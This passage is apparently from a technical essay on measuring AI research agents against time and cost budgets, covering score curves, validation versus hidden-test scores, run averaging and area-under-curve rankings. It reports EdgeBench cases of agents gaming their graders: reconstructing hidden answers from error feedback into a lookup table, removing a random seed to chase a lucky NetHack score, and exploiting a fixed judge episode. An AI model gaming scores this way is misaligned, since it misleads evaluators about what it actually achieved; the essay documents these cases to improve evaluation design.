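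AutoDataBench compares separate runs. The agent receives a task from a public collection, along with records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent must write a new task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves in one to four of six attempts, because a task that is always or never solved is of little use for training. A new task scores 0 if it falls outside this range or has a serious defect, such as being a copy of the original with the names changed. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the difficult decisions in the original attempts also come up in the new task.

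None of the five agents scored above 0.20 with the standard limit of 45 minutes. To find out whether time was the problem, Luo and colleagues gave the best of them, Kimi K3, 180 minutes on the same 24 original tasks. The agent knew its limit and could check the time remaining. Its average score at each time limit is based on two runs per task.

| Task suite | Score with 45 minutes | Score with 180 minutes |
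|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office work) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line and software work) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| All 24 tasks | 0.184 | 0.541 |

The overall score almost tripled, and scientific computing overtook office work as Kimi K3's best area. Each suite has only eight tasks, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.56 may be due to chance. The improvement within each suite is much larger than that gap.

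Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to better control of difficulty. An agent can learn how hard its draft is only by having DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt it, which takes time. In the 45-minute runs, agents spent most of the session reading the records and often did not finish this testing.

However, the two sets of runs differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, as well as in time limit. Kimi K3 ran at maximum effort in the 180-minute runs and at the default effort in the 45-minute runs. Luo and colleagues didn't make 45-minute runs at maximum effort, which would be needed to separate the two effects. They therefore claim only that the score went up, and don't attribute the factor of 2.9 to time alone. A smaller difference is that for AutomationBench at 180 minutes, they randomly picked two of the four runs per task.

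The longer runs averaged 139 minutes and $7.62, compared with 46 minutes and $2.23 for the shorter ones. The share of runs that produced a usable task rose from about 19% to 60%, but the cost per usable task hardly changed, from $11.88 to $12.62. The longer limit therefore helps someone who needs a usable task from a single run, but makes little difference to someone who wants as many usable tasks as possible for a fixed sum.

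### What to state about a budget

Readers can only interpret a score at a given budget if they know:

- the limit and how much of it the runs used, since Kimi K3 left 41 of its 180 minutes unused and Claude Code took about 7 of its 100 steps;
- what the count includes, particularly repeated input tokens, the compute for experiments and calls to other models;
- the hardware, how many jobs could run at once, and whether the clock kept running during outages;
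- for dollar budgets, the date of the prices and how much of the input came from a cache;
- what the agent knew about its limit, and whether it could check how much was left;
- whether scores at different budgets come from the same runs, and which other settings changed if they don't.

Publishing more than one unit also helps. If the harness records the time, token counts and number of experiments with every score, readers can plot the same run against whichever budget applies to them and recalculate the cost when prices change.

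## Recording the score while the agent works

To plot a score curve, an evaluator needs copies of the agent's work from many times during the run and a score for each copy. The harness can save a copy whenever the agent submits or at fixed intervals. A submission contains work the agent has marked as ready, but an agent that submits twice in 12 hours produces a curve with only two points. Copies saved at fixed intervals fill the gaps, but some will be from halfway through an edit, when the agent's program may not run.

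The scoring has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach. If the grader ran in the agent's workspace, the agent could read the hidden data or change the grading script, and slow evaluations would take processor time from its experiments. Several recent benchmarks therefore score each copy in a separate *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs.

### How EdgeBench records a run

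*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks in six areas, including scientific data analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Each model makes three independent 12-hour runs on every task. The agent works in a container that holds the task files and some local tests. When it submits, a server outside the container copies its files into a fresh judge container, runs the hidden tests there and deletes the judge container. The agent gets back whatever feedback the task allows, such as a score, a pass rate or a verdict on each test. If grading takes long, the agent can keep working while it waits.

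The harness also copies the workspace at fixed intervals and sends each copy to the judge for scoring. These scores show progress between submissions, and they don't help the agent because it never sees them.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had 12 hours to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. The agent submitted 224 times, with a required wait of 120 seconds between submissions. The harness also ran 23 hidden evaluations of the workspace, one every 30 minutes. The best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, but only 27 submissions raised it by at least 0.1 points. Without the submission scores, the evaluator would know the time of each improvement only to within half an hour.

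Frequent scoring can take a lot of time. Running a hidden evaluation every 30 minutes across a model's 402 runs would require 9,246 evaluations, which is manageable if each takes a few seconds but not if each takes an hour. Since the agent isn't waiting for these results, an evaluator can save copies of its work and grade them after the run. Each score then belongs on the curve at the time the copy was saved, not when grading finished.

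The agent never sees EdgeBench's hidden test cases, but it does see scores computed from them, so the judge's score is a validation score. During the benchmark's development, an agent exploited this feedback on a task that asked for predictions of the flow behind a cylinder. The judge returned the absolute error on each case. If an agent predicts 5 and learns that its error is 2, the answer must be 3 or 7. If it then predicts 6 and the error is 1, the answer is 7. The agent used the errors this way over more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers, and its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

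The team revised or excluded the affected tasks, reduced feedback that could reveal answers, and limited how often agents can submit. But the evaluations at fixed intervals use the same judge, so they would not expose an agent that had overfitted to it. Detecting that requires data that never influences the agent. Zou and colleagues keep such data for FML-bench, where agents see only validation results. After the last step, the framework runs the version with the best validation score once on the held-out test. This gives a trustworthy final score but doesn't show how the hidden-test score changed during the run.

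### Three curves from one run

An evaluator who scores every submission on both validation and hidden-test data can draw several different curves. Suppose an agent makes five submissions in ten hours:

| Hour | Validation score of the new submission | Best validation score so far | Hidden-test score of the new submission | Hidden-test score of the validation leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
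| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The *current score* is the score of the latest version of the agent's work. It shows when the agent broke something and how long the repair took. The best-so-far score on validation data shows how much progress the agent would estimate it had made.

The rightmost column shows the hidden-test score of the version a user would get by interrupting the run at that point, if the harness always returns the version with the best validation score. This score can fall. At hour 8, a new submission takes the lead on validation with 0.50 but scores only 0.38 on the hidden test, less than the version it replaces. It may have been lucky on the validation data, or the agent may have tuned it to some quirk of that data. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* records this score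 over time by running the hidden tests on each new validation leader, and one of its published curves drops.

One could also plot the best hidden-test score so far, which would end at 0.47 in this example. This curve shows the best result the agent found, but it overstates what the agent could have delivered, because neither the agent nor the user could have known that the submission at hour 10 was the one to keep.

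### Progress from noise alone

Most scores contain some luck. A program's running time varies between measurements, and a model's accuracy depends on the random numbers used in training and on which examples are in the validation set. A best-so-far curve shows only the highest score to date, so lucky measurements can raise it even if the agent achieves nothing.

Suppose an agent tries *n* variants that are all exactly as good as the original, and measures each one once. If the measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best measurement is expected to exceed the true score by

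σ × *E*(*n*), where *E*(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is the probability of a value below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. If the agent measures every variant *m* times and compares the means, σ shrinks to σ/√*m*, and the expected excess shrinks by the same factor. The table gives the expected excess in units of σ.

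| Variants tried | One measurement each | Mean of 8 measurements each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.15 |

For example, if every variant has a true accuracy of 0.80 and σ is 0.01, the best of 100 single measurements will be around 0.825. The curve leading up to it would look like real progress, with fast gains at first and slower ones later. Real variants often share code and validation data, so their errors are partly the same and the excess is usually smaller than in the table.

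Measuring every variant eight times lowers the apparent accuracy to about 0.809, but takes 800 measurements instead of 100. At five minutes each on one machine, that is 67 hours instead of about 8. A faster method is to measure every variant once, then measure only the ten best another eight times each and choose by the new results. This takes 180 measurements, and the expected excess is about 0.54σ. An evaluator who only wants an unbiased score for the chosen variant can measure it once more and report the new result, which is still noisy but no longer inflated by the selection. METR, for instance, re-validated NanoGPT runs in its comparison of agents with people.

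The hidden-test score of the candidate with the best validation score is a fresh measurement of this kind, provided that the hidden test did not influence the choice. Repeating a measurement on the same validation examples is less effective because it averages out the randomness of training but not the luck in which examples the set contains. The evaluator needs new data to average out that luck.

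Two more cases from EdgeBench's development show how agents can exploit scoring that is noisy or that never varies. In the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed from its program after working out that more variable results would give it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. In a task about teaching a simulated robot to walk, the judge always used the same episode. One agent scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. Repeating the judge's measurement would have given 301.5 every time. For tasks like these, the EdgeBench team now averages scores over several random seeds that agents don't know.

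Counting how often a run sets a new best score also helps to tell progress from luck. If *n* equally good variants get independent scores without ties, the expected number of new bests, including the first score, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, or about 5 for 100 variants, whatever the size of the noise. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-hour run in which the AiScientist system set 18 new bests in 74 experiments on a task about detecting insults in online comments. Luck alone would produce about 5. The gravitational-wave run had 27 improvements, compared with about 6 expected by luck. Both agents therefore almost certainly improved the score they were optimising, but the count can't show how much of the improvement carries over to new data.

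### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench, validation and hidden-test scores have differed enough to affect conclusions about whether longer runs help. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the harness AIDE through 24-hour runs on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 mostly easier competitions. AIDE's medal rate kept rising when judged by its own validation scores, but on the test data it levelled off and then fell slightly.

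To find out where the loss came from, Toledo and colleagues compared AIDE and three of their own agents under three conditions. In the first, which is the normal setup, the agent used validation scores both to choose which program to work on next and to choose which one to submit. In the second, validation scores still guided the search, but test scores determined the final choice. In the third, test scores did both. The last two conditions are only for analysis, since no real user has the test answers. The comparison of MLE-bench results in *Pro² Agent* excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set.

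Using test scores throughout the search raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using them only to choose the final program raised it by 9 to 13 points. That was the full gain for the two agents with more elaborate search methods, and more than 60% of it for the two that always continued from their best program. The agents had therefore usually found better programs than the ones they submitted, but failed to recognise them.

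A better selection method would probably gain less than the 9 to 13 points, because the highest test score among many programs is partly luck, just as the highest validation score is. As a partial remedy, Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. This improved performance by about 10%, which is probably also an overestimate for the same reason.

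An agent can lose on the test because it has fitted its programs to one particular validation set, or because its validation scores are unreliable in the first place. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tried to separate these explanations on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with eight GPUs and 72 hours per run. In one version of their system, the agents split the data and computed validation scores themselves, as in the earlier work. In the other, the harness divided the labelled data once, before the search began:

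- 80% went to the agents for training.
- 10% served to score each program during the search. The agents saw the score but not the correct answers.
- 10% served only to choose the final program.

A separate container did all the scoring, including scoring every program on the real test set. It hid the test-set results from both the agents and the search, but saved them so Hambardzumyan and colleagues could draw the hidden-test curve afterwards. The table shows the agents' average percentile among the human entrants.

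| Validation method | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Harness scores on fixed, hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The system kept improving for three days with fixed, hidden data, although the agents had 20% less data to train on. It gained nothing after the first day with self-reported scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the second result as a peak followed by a decline, as Toledo and colleagues had found. But the score fell by only 0.5 points between 24 and 72 hours, far less than the standard error of about 4 points, so a plateau fits the figures just as well.

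Choosing the final program by its score on unseen data, instead of on the data used during the search, made almost no difference, and test performance kept rising either way. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, choosing by that data should have worked noticeably worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits of the data, rather than memorisation. They also found bugs in the agents' own evaluation code that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data.

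This is good evidence against overfitting as the main problem in runs of this length. It's less clear which change helped most, because the new protocol fixed the split, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents all at once. Most of the benefit had also appeared by hour 3, when the two versions were already 16.5 points apart. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out real overfitting when agents get more compute.

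Even with the new protocol, choosing by test score would have gained about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72, so a curve of validation scores still can't replace one of hidden-test scores. This gap can't be compared directly with the older one of 9–13 points, which counts medals on a different set of competitions.

### Averaging runs that start late, stop early or crash

A single run gives a jagged curve, so evaluators average many runs. *EdgeBench* averages its 402 curves per model by taking the mean score across runs at each point in time. Missing scores complicate the averaging, since some agents need hours to produce anything valid, while others stop early or crash.

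Chen and colleagues average only the runs that are valid at each moment. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the best validation score of run *i* so far and *n*(*t*) is the number of valid runs at time *t*, their curve is

mean(*t*) = (*x*₁(*t*) + *x*₂(*t*) + … ) / *n*(*t*)

where the sum covers only the valid runs. The trouble is that *n*(*t*) changes, so two points on the curve may describe different groups of runs. Suppose there are three runs. Run 1 scores 0.60 at hour 1 and 0.70 at hour 4. Run 2 scores 0.50 at hour 2 and never improves. Run 3 has nothing valid until hour 6, when it scores 0.10, and it crashes at hour 8.

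| Hour | Valid runs | Mean of the valid runs | Mean of all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The last column counts a run as 0 before its first valid result and keeps its best score after a crash. The mean of the valid runs falls at hour 6, even though no run got worse, because run 3 produced its first valid result. It rises at hour 8, even though no run improved, because run 3 crashed and dropped out of the mean.

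This could matter for Chen and colleagues' own comparison of AiScientist, AIDE and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each system three times on each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, for a total of 66 runs per system. AiScientist and Codex ended every run with a valid submission, but AIDE did so in only 44. If AIDE's 22 failed runs never entered its average, its curve shows only its more successful runs. AiScientist started more slowly than both other systems and overtook them later. Its late lead over AIDE would probably be larger if the failed runs counted as 0. The early part of the curves is harder to interpret, because a system that quickly gets results on easy competitions can have a high average while most of its runs have no score yet.

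Chen and colleagues also compare pairs of runs on the same competition and report how often AiScientist is ahead, counting a tie as half. This measure depends less than the average score on which competitions have results, and extreme scores can't dominate it. AiScientist leads in most pairs before its average score overtakes the others'.

For most purposes, the mean over all runs is the safer choice. Counting a run as 0 until it has a valid result reflects what a user would have at that moment, as long as 0 is a sensible value on the benchmark's scale. It is in AutoLab, but on the AIRS-Bench scale an agent with no valid result would tie with the worst valid result.

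Keeping the last best score is also reasonable when an agent decides to stop, because the user still has that version. It's less fair when a server fault ends the run, since the agent might have gone on to improve. EdgeBench's harness tries to resume runs after crashes, temporary server failures and voluntary exits. Some EdgeBench results, including several for GPT-5.4, are still based on fewer than three valid runs per task, and these are marked in the score tables. Leaving out an interrupted run entirely keeps the same set of runs at every point on the curve, but it can bias the average if crashes are more common on long or difficult tasks.

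Averaging within each task first, as is usual, matters more when runs are missing, because pooling all runs would give a task on which no run crashed more weight than one that lost two of its three runs. Publishing *n*(*t*) next to the curve lets readers check whether a rise or fall coincides with a change in the group.

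## Turning a score curve into one number

When the curves of two agents cross, as they often do, it is unclear which agent is better. Ranking the agents or choosing between them requires a rule that reduces each curve to a number. In the formulas below, *s*(*t*) is an agent's score after using a budget of *t*, and *T* is the total budget. For agents A and B, *t* is in hours and *T* is 24.

### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

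The simplest rule is to read the curve at a single budget *b*:

score at a fixed budget = *s*(*b*)

The final score is the special case *s*(*T*). As before, A is ahead at 12 hours and B at 24 hours. An evaluator can also average the readings at *k* checkpoints:

checkpoint average = (*s*(*b*₁) + *s*(*b*₂) + … + *s*(*b*ₖ)) / *k*

The average depends on where the checkpoints are. With readings every six hours, A averages 0.50 and B 0.45. With readings at hours 3, 6, 12 and 24, A averages 0.475 and B 0.325. Publishing the readings separately is usually better, because readers can then look up the one closest to their own budget.

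One can also fix a score *x* and ask how much budget the agent needs to reach it:

time to target: τ(*x*) = the smallest *t* for which *s*(*t*) ≥ *x*

| Target score | Agent A | Agent B | B's time divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 |
| 0.40 | 1 hour | 16 hours | 16 |
| 0.50 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 |
| 0.60 | not reached | 16 hours | – |

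Both approaches come from the benchmarking of optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. Most theoretical work on these algorithms measured only the average number of evaluations needed to find the optimum. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) calls this measure very coarse and credits Jansen and Zarges with proposing to measure the expected solution quality after a fixed budget instead. The origin of fixed-target measures is less clear, but *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) traces the first explicit definition in this branch of theory to a paper about fixed budgets.

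*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms and argues for measuring the time taken to reach fixed targets. Times can be compared as ratios, so "A reaches 0.50 four times as fast as B" has a clear meaning. It is less clear what "B's final score is 20% higher" means, because we don't know how much harder it is to reach 0.60 than 0.50. Times to target also don't depend on the scoring scale. Agents C and D swapped places when the scale changed from linear to logarithmic, but the time an agent needs to get a program's runtime down to 100 milliseconds is the same on both scales.

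This is a good argument when a task has a natural target, such as a pass mark or the score of the system already in use. Without one, the choice of target matters a lot. In the table, A is 2 to 16 times as fast as B, depending on the target, and A never reaches 0.60. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) argues for fixed budgets instead, because every real computation has a limited budget, so the score at that budget always exists.

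Hansen and colleagues partly avoid the choice by using many targets at once (51 in one example) and plotting the share an algorithm has reached by each budget. For a single run with evenly spaced targets, this plot would reproduce the score curve.

### Runs that never reach the target

Some runs never reach a given target, and *IOHanalyzer* (2020), a tool for analysing optimisation algorithms, allows their time to be infinite. This is accurate, but a single such run makes the average infinite. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example with 100 problems. One algorithm solves 99 of them in a second each and gets stuck on the last, while another solves none. If the unsuccessful runs never end, both algorithms have an infinite average time, although nearly everyone would prefer the one that solves 99.

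Suppose agents E and F each make five runs with a limit of 24 hours. E reaches the target at hours 6, 10 and 20 and misses it twice. F always reaches it at hour 22. Averaging only the successful runs gives 12 hours for E and 22 for F, which ignores E's failures. The usual remedy in continuous optimisation is to include the time spent on failed runs:

average runtime = (time to target in successful runs + full length of failed runs) / number of successful runs

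For E this is (6 + 10 + 20 + 24 + 24) / 3 = 28 hours. It estimates how long a user would need if they restarted the agent from scratch after every failure. Hansen and colleagues also simulate such restarts by drawing recorded runs at random until one succeeds and adding up the times. They repeat this hundreds of times to see how much the total varies.

Researchers working on route planning and logic problems more often use the *penalised average runtime*, which counts each failed run as a multiple of the time limit. PAR2 counts it as twice the limit and PAR10 as ten times. A variant takes the median instead of the mean.

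| Rule | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of successful runs only | 12 hours | 22 hours |
| Average runtime with restarts | 28 hours | 22 hours |
| PAR2 | 26.4 hours | 22 hours |
| PAR10 | 103.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Median, with either penalty | 20 hours | 22 hours |

The penalty is arbitrary, and Graham and colleagues point out that a penalised average can fall when the limit rises. If the limit were 30 hours and one of E's failed runs reached the target at hour 26, E's PAR2 would drop to 24.4 hours, even though the agent hasn't changed.

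The restart average has a more natural meaning, but it depends on when failed runs stop. If E had stopped after two hours in both of its failed runs, its average would be 13.3 hours and it would beat F easily. One could see this as a flaw or as fair credit for stopping failing runs early. Using the restart average also assumes that the user can recognise a success, which is reasonable for a speed-up but less so for a hidden-test score.

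Small samples are a bigger problem for agents than for optimisation algorithms. Hansen and colleagues note that even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than 0 in 15 at the 5% level, and agent benchmarks often have only three runs per task.

### The area under the curve

The *area under the score curve* is the average score held over the whole run:

area = (1/*T*) × ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) d*t*

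For a step curve, this means multiplying each score by the time the agent held it:

- A: (3 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.50) / 24 = 0.467
- B: (4 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.60) / 24 = 0.342

A is therefore well ahead on area, although B has the higher final score. The area is closely related to time to target. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the curve never falls,

area = ∫₀¹ max(0, 1 − τ(*x*)/*T*) d*x*

Each possible target score counts for the fraction of the run that remains when the agent reaches it. Agent A reaches every target up to 0.40 at hour 1 and those between 0.40 and 0.50 at hour 4, which gives 0.40 × 23/24 + 0.10 × 20/24 = 0.467 again. Targets the agent misses count for 0, so there is no need to choose a penalty.

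The evaluator still has to choose the length of the window, which can change the ranking. B scores higher than A from hour 16, but its slow start leaves it with a smaller area at first. If both scores stayed flat after hour 24, the areas would be equal at 54 hours, and B's would be larger in any longer window.

Evaluators who want every doubling of the budget to count equally can use a logarithmic time axis instead. Starting at time *t*₁, the formula is

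log-time area = 1 / ln(*T*/*t*₁) × ∫ *s*(*t*)/*t* d*t*, with *t* running from *t*₁ to *T*

From hour 1 to hour 24, A scores 0.456 and B scores 0.204. Half of the weight falls before hour 4.9, when B's score is still only 0.10. If both scores stayed flat after hour 24, B would need about 73,700 hours, or more than eight years, to overtake A on this measure.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the evaluator has to decide where it starts. *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes* (2011) describes a problem with this choice in a contest where programs chose which examples to have labelled. The organisers measured the area under the score curve on a logarithmic axis that started at one example. If a program asked for 1,000 examples in its next request, the first step had a weight of about 10 and the following step a weight of 1. A program's result therefore depended heavily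 on how well it did with almost no data.

The organisers of AutoDL, a 2019 contest for programs that train classifiers without human help, softened the start of the axis by adding a constant *t*₀ to the clock. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022), in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, give the formula:

AutoDL area = 1 / ln(1 + *T*/*t*₀) × ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) / (*t* + *t*₀) d*t*

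A very large *t*₀ gives the ordinary area under the curve, and a *t*₀ close to 0 gives the score at the start. AutoDL allowed 20 minutes per dataset and set *t*₀ to one minute, so the first minute had 23% of the weight. When Liu and colleagues tested other values, two teams with crossing curves swapped ranks on one dataset, but the overall ranking across ten datasets hardly changed.

I do not expect the same stability from research agents, since most AutoDL programs had finished improving within the 20 minutes. When Liu and colleagues gave several versions of the winning programs two hours, the final score changed by more than 0.05 in only 13 of 72 cases. They also complained that measuring area against time mixed gains from better algorithms with gains from better engineering, such as faster data loading. For future contests, they considered using the number of training examples or computing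 operations instead of time.

With *t*₀ = 1 hour, A scores 0.364 and B scores 0.181. No value of *t*₀ puts B ahead over 24 hours, because A leads for most of the run and the formula never gives a late hour more weight than an early one.

### Gain per doubling and score net of cost

Someone deciding whether to extend a run cares less about the average so far than about what more time will bring. One measure of this is

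gain per doubling = (*s*(*b*₂) − *s*(*b*₁)) / log₂(*b*₂/*b*₁)

Neither A nor B gains anything from hour 6 to hour 12. From hour 12 to hour 24, B gains 0.30 and A still gains nothing. Single runs improve in jumps, so the measure makes more sense for averages over many runs. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on EdgeBench rose by 6.7 points when the time doubled from two to four hours, and by about 3.5 points per doubling from hour 4 to hour 12. A high gain doesn't mean a high score, since an agent that starts at zero has more room to improve.

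The cost of running the agent can also be subtracted. If raising the score from 0 to 1 is worth *v* dollars and each hour costs *c* dollars, then

net value = *v* × *s*(*t*) − *c* × *t*

and the user should stop at whichever *t* makes this highest. Suppose *v* is $1,000 and, as before, A costs $20 an hour and B costs $2. It is best to stop A at hour 4, for a net value of $500 − $80 = $420, and B at hour 16, for $600 − $32 = $568. So B is the better choice if the user doesn't mind waiting. If waiting costs the user more than about $12 an hour on top, A is better.

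Few people can say what 0.1 points on a benchmark are worth to them. Human-based measures avoid this problem by comparing the agent's spending with what people need for the same result. But leaving the value of a solution out of a measure can imply an odd value for it. Graham and colleagues consider a user who earns *v* dollars for a solved problem and pays for every second of computing. If *v* is 0, maximising this user's profit is the same as minimising the average runtime, with failed runs counted at the time limit. Ranking algorithms by that average therefore implies that solving the problem is worth nothing.

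### AutoResearchExam

AutoResearchExam, which the company Bespoke Labs published on 9 September 2026, ranks agents by the area under their score curves. The benchmark has 29 open-ended machine-learning research tasks, such as making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. Each run lasts 24 hours. All models use the same harness, Terminus 2, with no internet access and the highest reasoning effort available at the time of the runs. An agent may submit as often as it likes, and after each submission it learns its validation score and the time left.

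To normalise the raw scores, Bespoke Labs first expresses the agent's progress as a number *u*, which is 0 at a simple baseline and 1 at a strong reference solution. It then computes

reward = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *u* / (1 + *u*)

where *r* is the reward for the baseline, usually 0. The reference solution then earns 0.5. The formula for *u* depends on the kind of metric:

| Kind of metric | Progress *u* |
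|---|---|
| No limits, such as the return in a game | improvement over the baseline / the reference's improvement |
| Positive and without an upper limit, such as a speed-up | log₂(1 + the agent's improvement / the reference's improvement) |
| Known best value, such as accuracy | log(baseline's error / agent's error) / log(baseline's error / reference's error) |

As on the AIRS-Bench scale, the same improvement in accuracy raises the reward more when accuracy is already high. If the baseline has an accuracy of 0.10 and the reference 0.90, going from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the reward by 0.05, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 raises it by 0.12. For metrics without an upper limit, the reward approaches 1 but never reaches it, so strong agents don't all get the same top score. On the speed-up scale, Claude Opus 4.6's 42-fold speed-up on the AutoLab attention task would get a reward of 0.74, and doubling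 that speed would raise the reward to 0.79.

The headline measure is the "area under the AutoResearch curve", or AUARC:

AUARC = (*r*₁ × Δ*t*₁ + *r*₂ × Δ*t*₂ + … ) / *T*

Here *r*ᵢ is the hidden-test reward of the submission with the best validation score during interval *i*, and Δ*t*ᵢ is the length of that interval. To see how much of the visible progress carries over to new data, Bespoke Labs also computes the area from validation rewards. It averages both areas over the tasks and reports

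relative gap = (*V* − *H*) / max(|*V*|, |*H*|)

where *V* is the average validation area and *H* the average hidden-test area.

If we treat the scores as rewards in the earlier example of five submissions in ten hours, the validation area is (2 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.385 and the hidden-test area is (2 × 0.31 + 5 × 0.42 + 2 × 0.38) / 10 = 0.348, a gap of about 10%. But at the end of the run, the validation score is 0.50 and the hidden-test score is 0.38, a gap of 24%. Averaging over time can therefore hide overfitting that starts late. Averaging over tasks can hide it too, since a task with a lucky hidden-test score offsets one with a real loss. Bespoke Labs adds that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden test may, for example, just be harder.

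The ranking of the two leading models depends on the time window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often starts with a strong solution and had the higher hidden-test reward for about the first three hours. After that, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on average, and by hour 22 it also had a narrow lead in area under the curve. A ranking by area can therefore favour an early leader for many hours after another agent has overtaken it. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* presents Astra's early lead as the most striking case of different models doing better in different time windows.

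The order of these two models seems uncertain to me, because a narrow lead over 29 tasks could easily be luck. All the results come from Bespoke Labs, and no one seems to have checked them independently yet, though other groups could, since the tasks are on GitHub. To test whether its harness affects the ranking, Bespoke Labs also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code and Codex, on five tasks for 12 hours. The two models kept their order, which is reassuring but weak evidence, because two models can only keep their order or swap, and the test didn't include Astra or Fable 5.1.

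### How often one agent is ahead

Chen and colleagues call the result of their pairwise comparisons the *lead rate*. It uses runs matched by task and random seed. If *w*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 when AiScientist is ahead in pair *i* at time *t*, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when it is behind, then for *n* pairs

lead rate(*t*) = (*w*₁(*t*) + *w*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Suppose that after six hours AiScientist has scores of 0.52, 0.61 and 0.30 on three tasks and its rival has 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. AiScientist leads in two of three pairs, but its average is 0.48 against 0.60. It could lead most pairs before its average caught up because its early wins were narrow and some of its remaining losses were large. The lead rate is useful to someone who will use an agent on many different tasks and wants to know how often it would be the better choice, but it doesn't measure how far the agent trails on the other tasks.

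Chen and colleagues estimate the uncertainty as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the lead rate and *n* is the number of pairs. For 66 pairs and a lead rate of 60%, this is about 6 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 66 pairs come from only 22 competitions, and an agent that does well on a competition once is likely to do so again. If the three pairs from each competition always agreed, the uncertainty would be about 10 points.

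They also plot the share of runs that have reached their final best score by each time. A reaches its final best score at hour 4 and B at hour 16. Many AiScientist runs reached theirs late, which suggests that a shorter time limit would have lowered some of the system's final scores.

### When the deadline is unknown

Area gives credit for speed even when only the result matters. Someone who cares only about the result after 24 hours should prefer B.

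The best argument for using the area under the curve is that people often don't know when they will need the result. A colleague may ask for it early, or a server may fail. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and *T*, the expected score at the deadline is the area under the curve. For problems that are either solved or not, Graham and colleagues derive the matching rule that a solution at time *t* should get a weight of 1 − *t*/*T*, which is also the weight of each target in the area formula above.

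They extend the argument to users who know other things about their deadline, and recommend the deadline distribution that adds the fewest assumptions. This is a uniform distribution if the user knows only the latest possible deadline, and an exponential distribution if the user knows only the average. With an exponential distribution, an average deadline of 24 hours and flat scores after hour 24, A would have an expected score of 0.468 and B 0.402. B would overtake A if the average deadline were longer than about 46 hours. Similarly, the log-time area is the expected score for a deadline equally likely to fall in each doubling of the time.

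These assumptions can matter a lot in practice. Graham and colleagues took 972 configurations of a program that solves logic problems and found the best one under each of four assumptions about the deadline. In the worst case, the configuration that was best under one assumption achieved 63% of the value available under another. They also rescored one track of a 2021 solver competition, and each assumption gave a different top three.

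I find the reply convincing for a public benchmark, whose readers have many different deadlines, but not for a company that always runs its agents overnight. Agents may also plan around a known deadline. In AutoResearchExam the agent knows it has 24 hours, so the area under its score curve may be lower than if it expected an interruption. To measure how well agents cope with an unknown deadline, an evaluator would have to hide the limit and tell the agents that the run could end at any time.

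The table shows which agent is the better choice for several decisions, and which number to use.

| Decision | Number to use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent to run for exactly 24 hours | Score at 24 hours | B |
| Which to run if the result may be needed at any time that day | Area over 24 hours | A |
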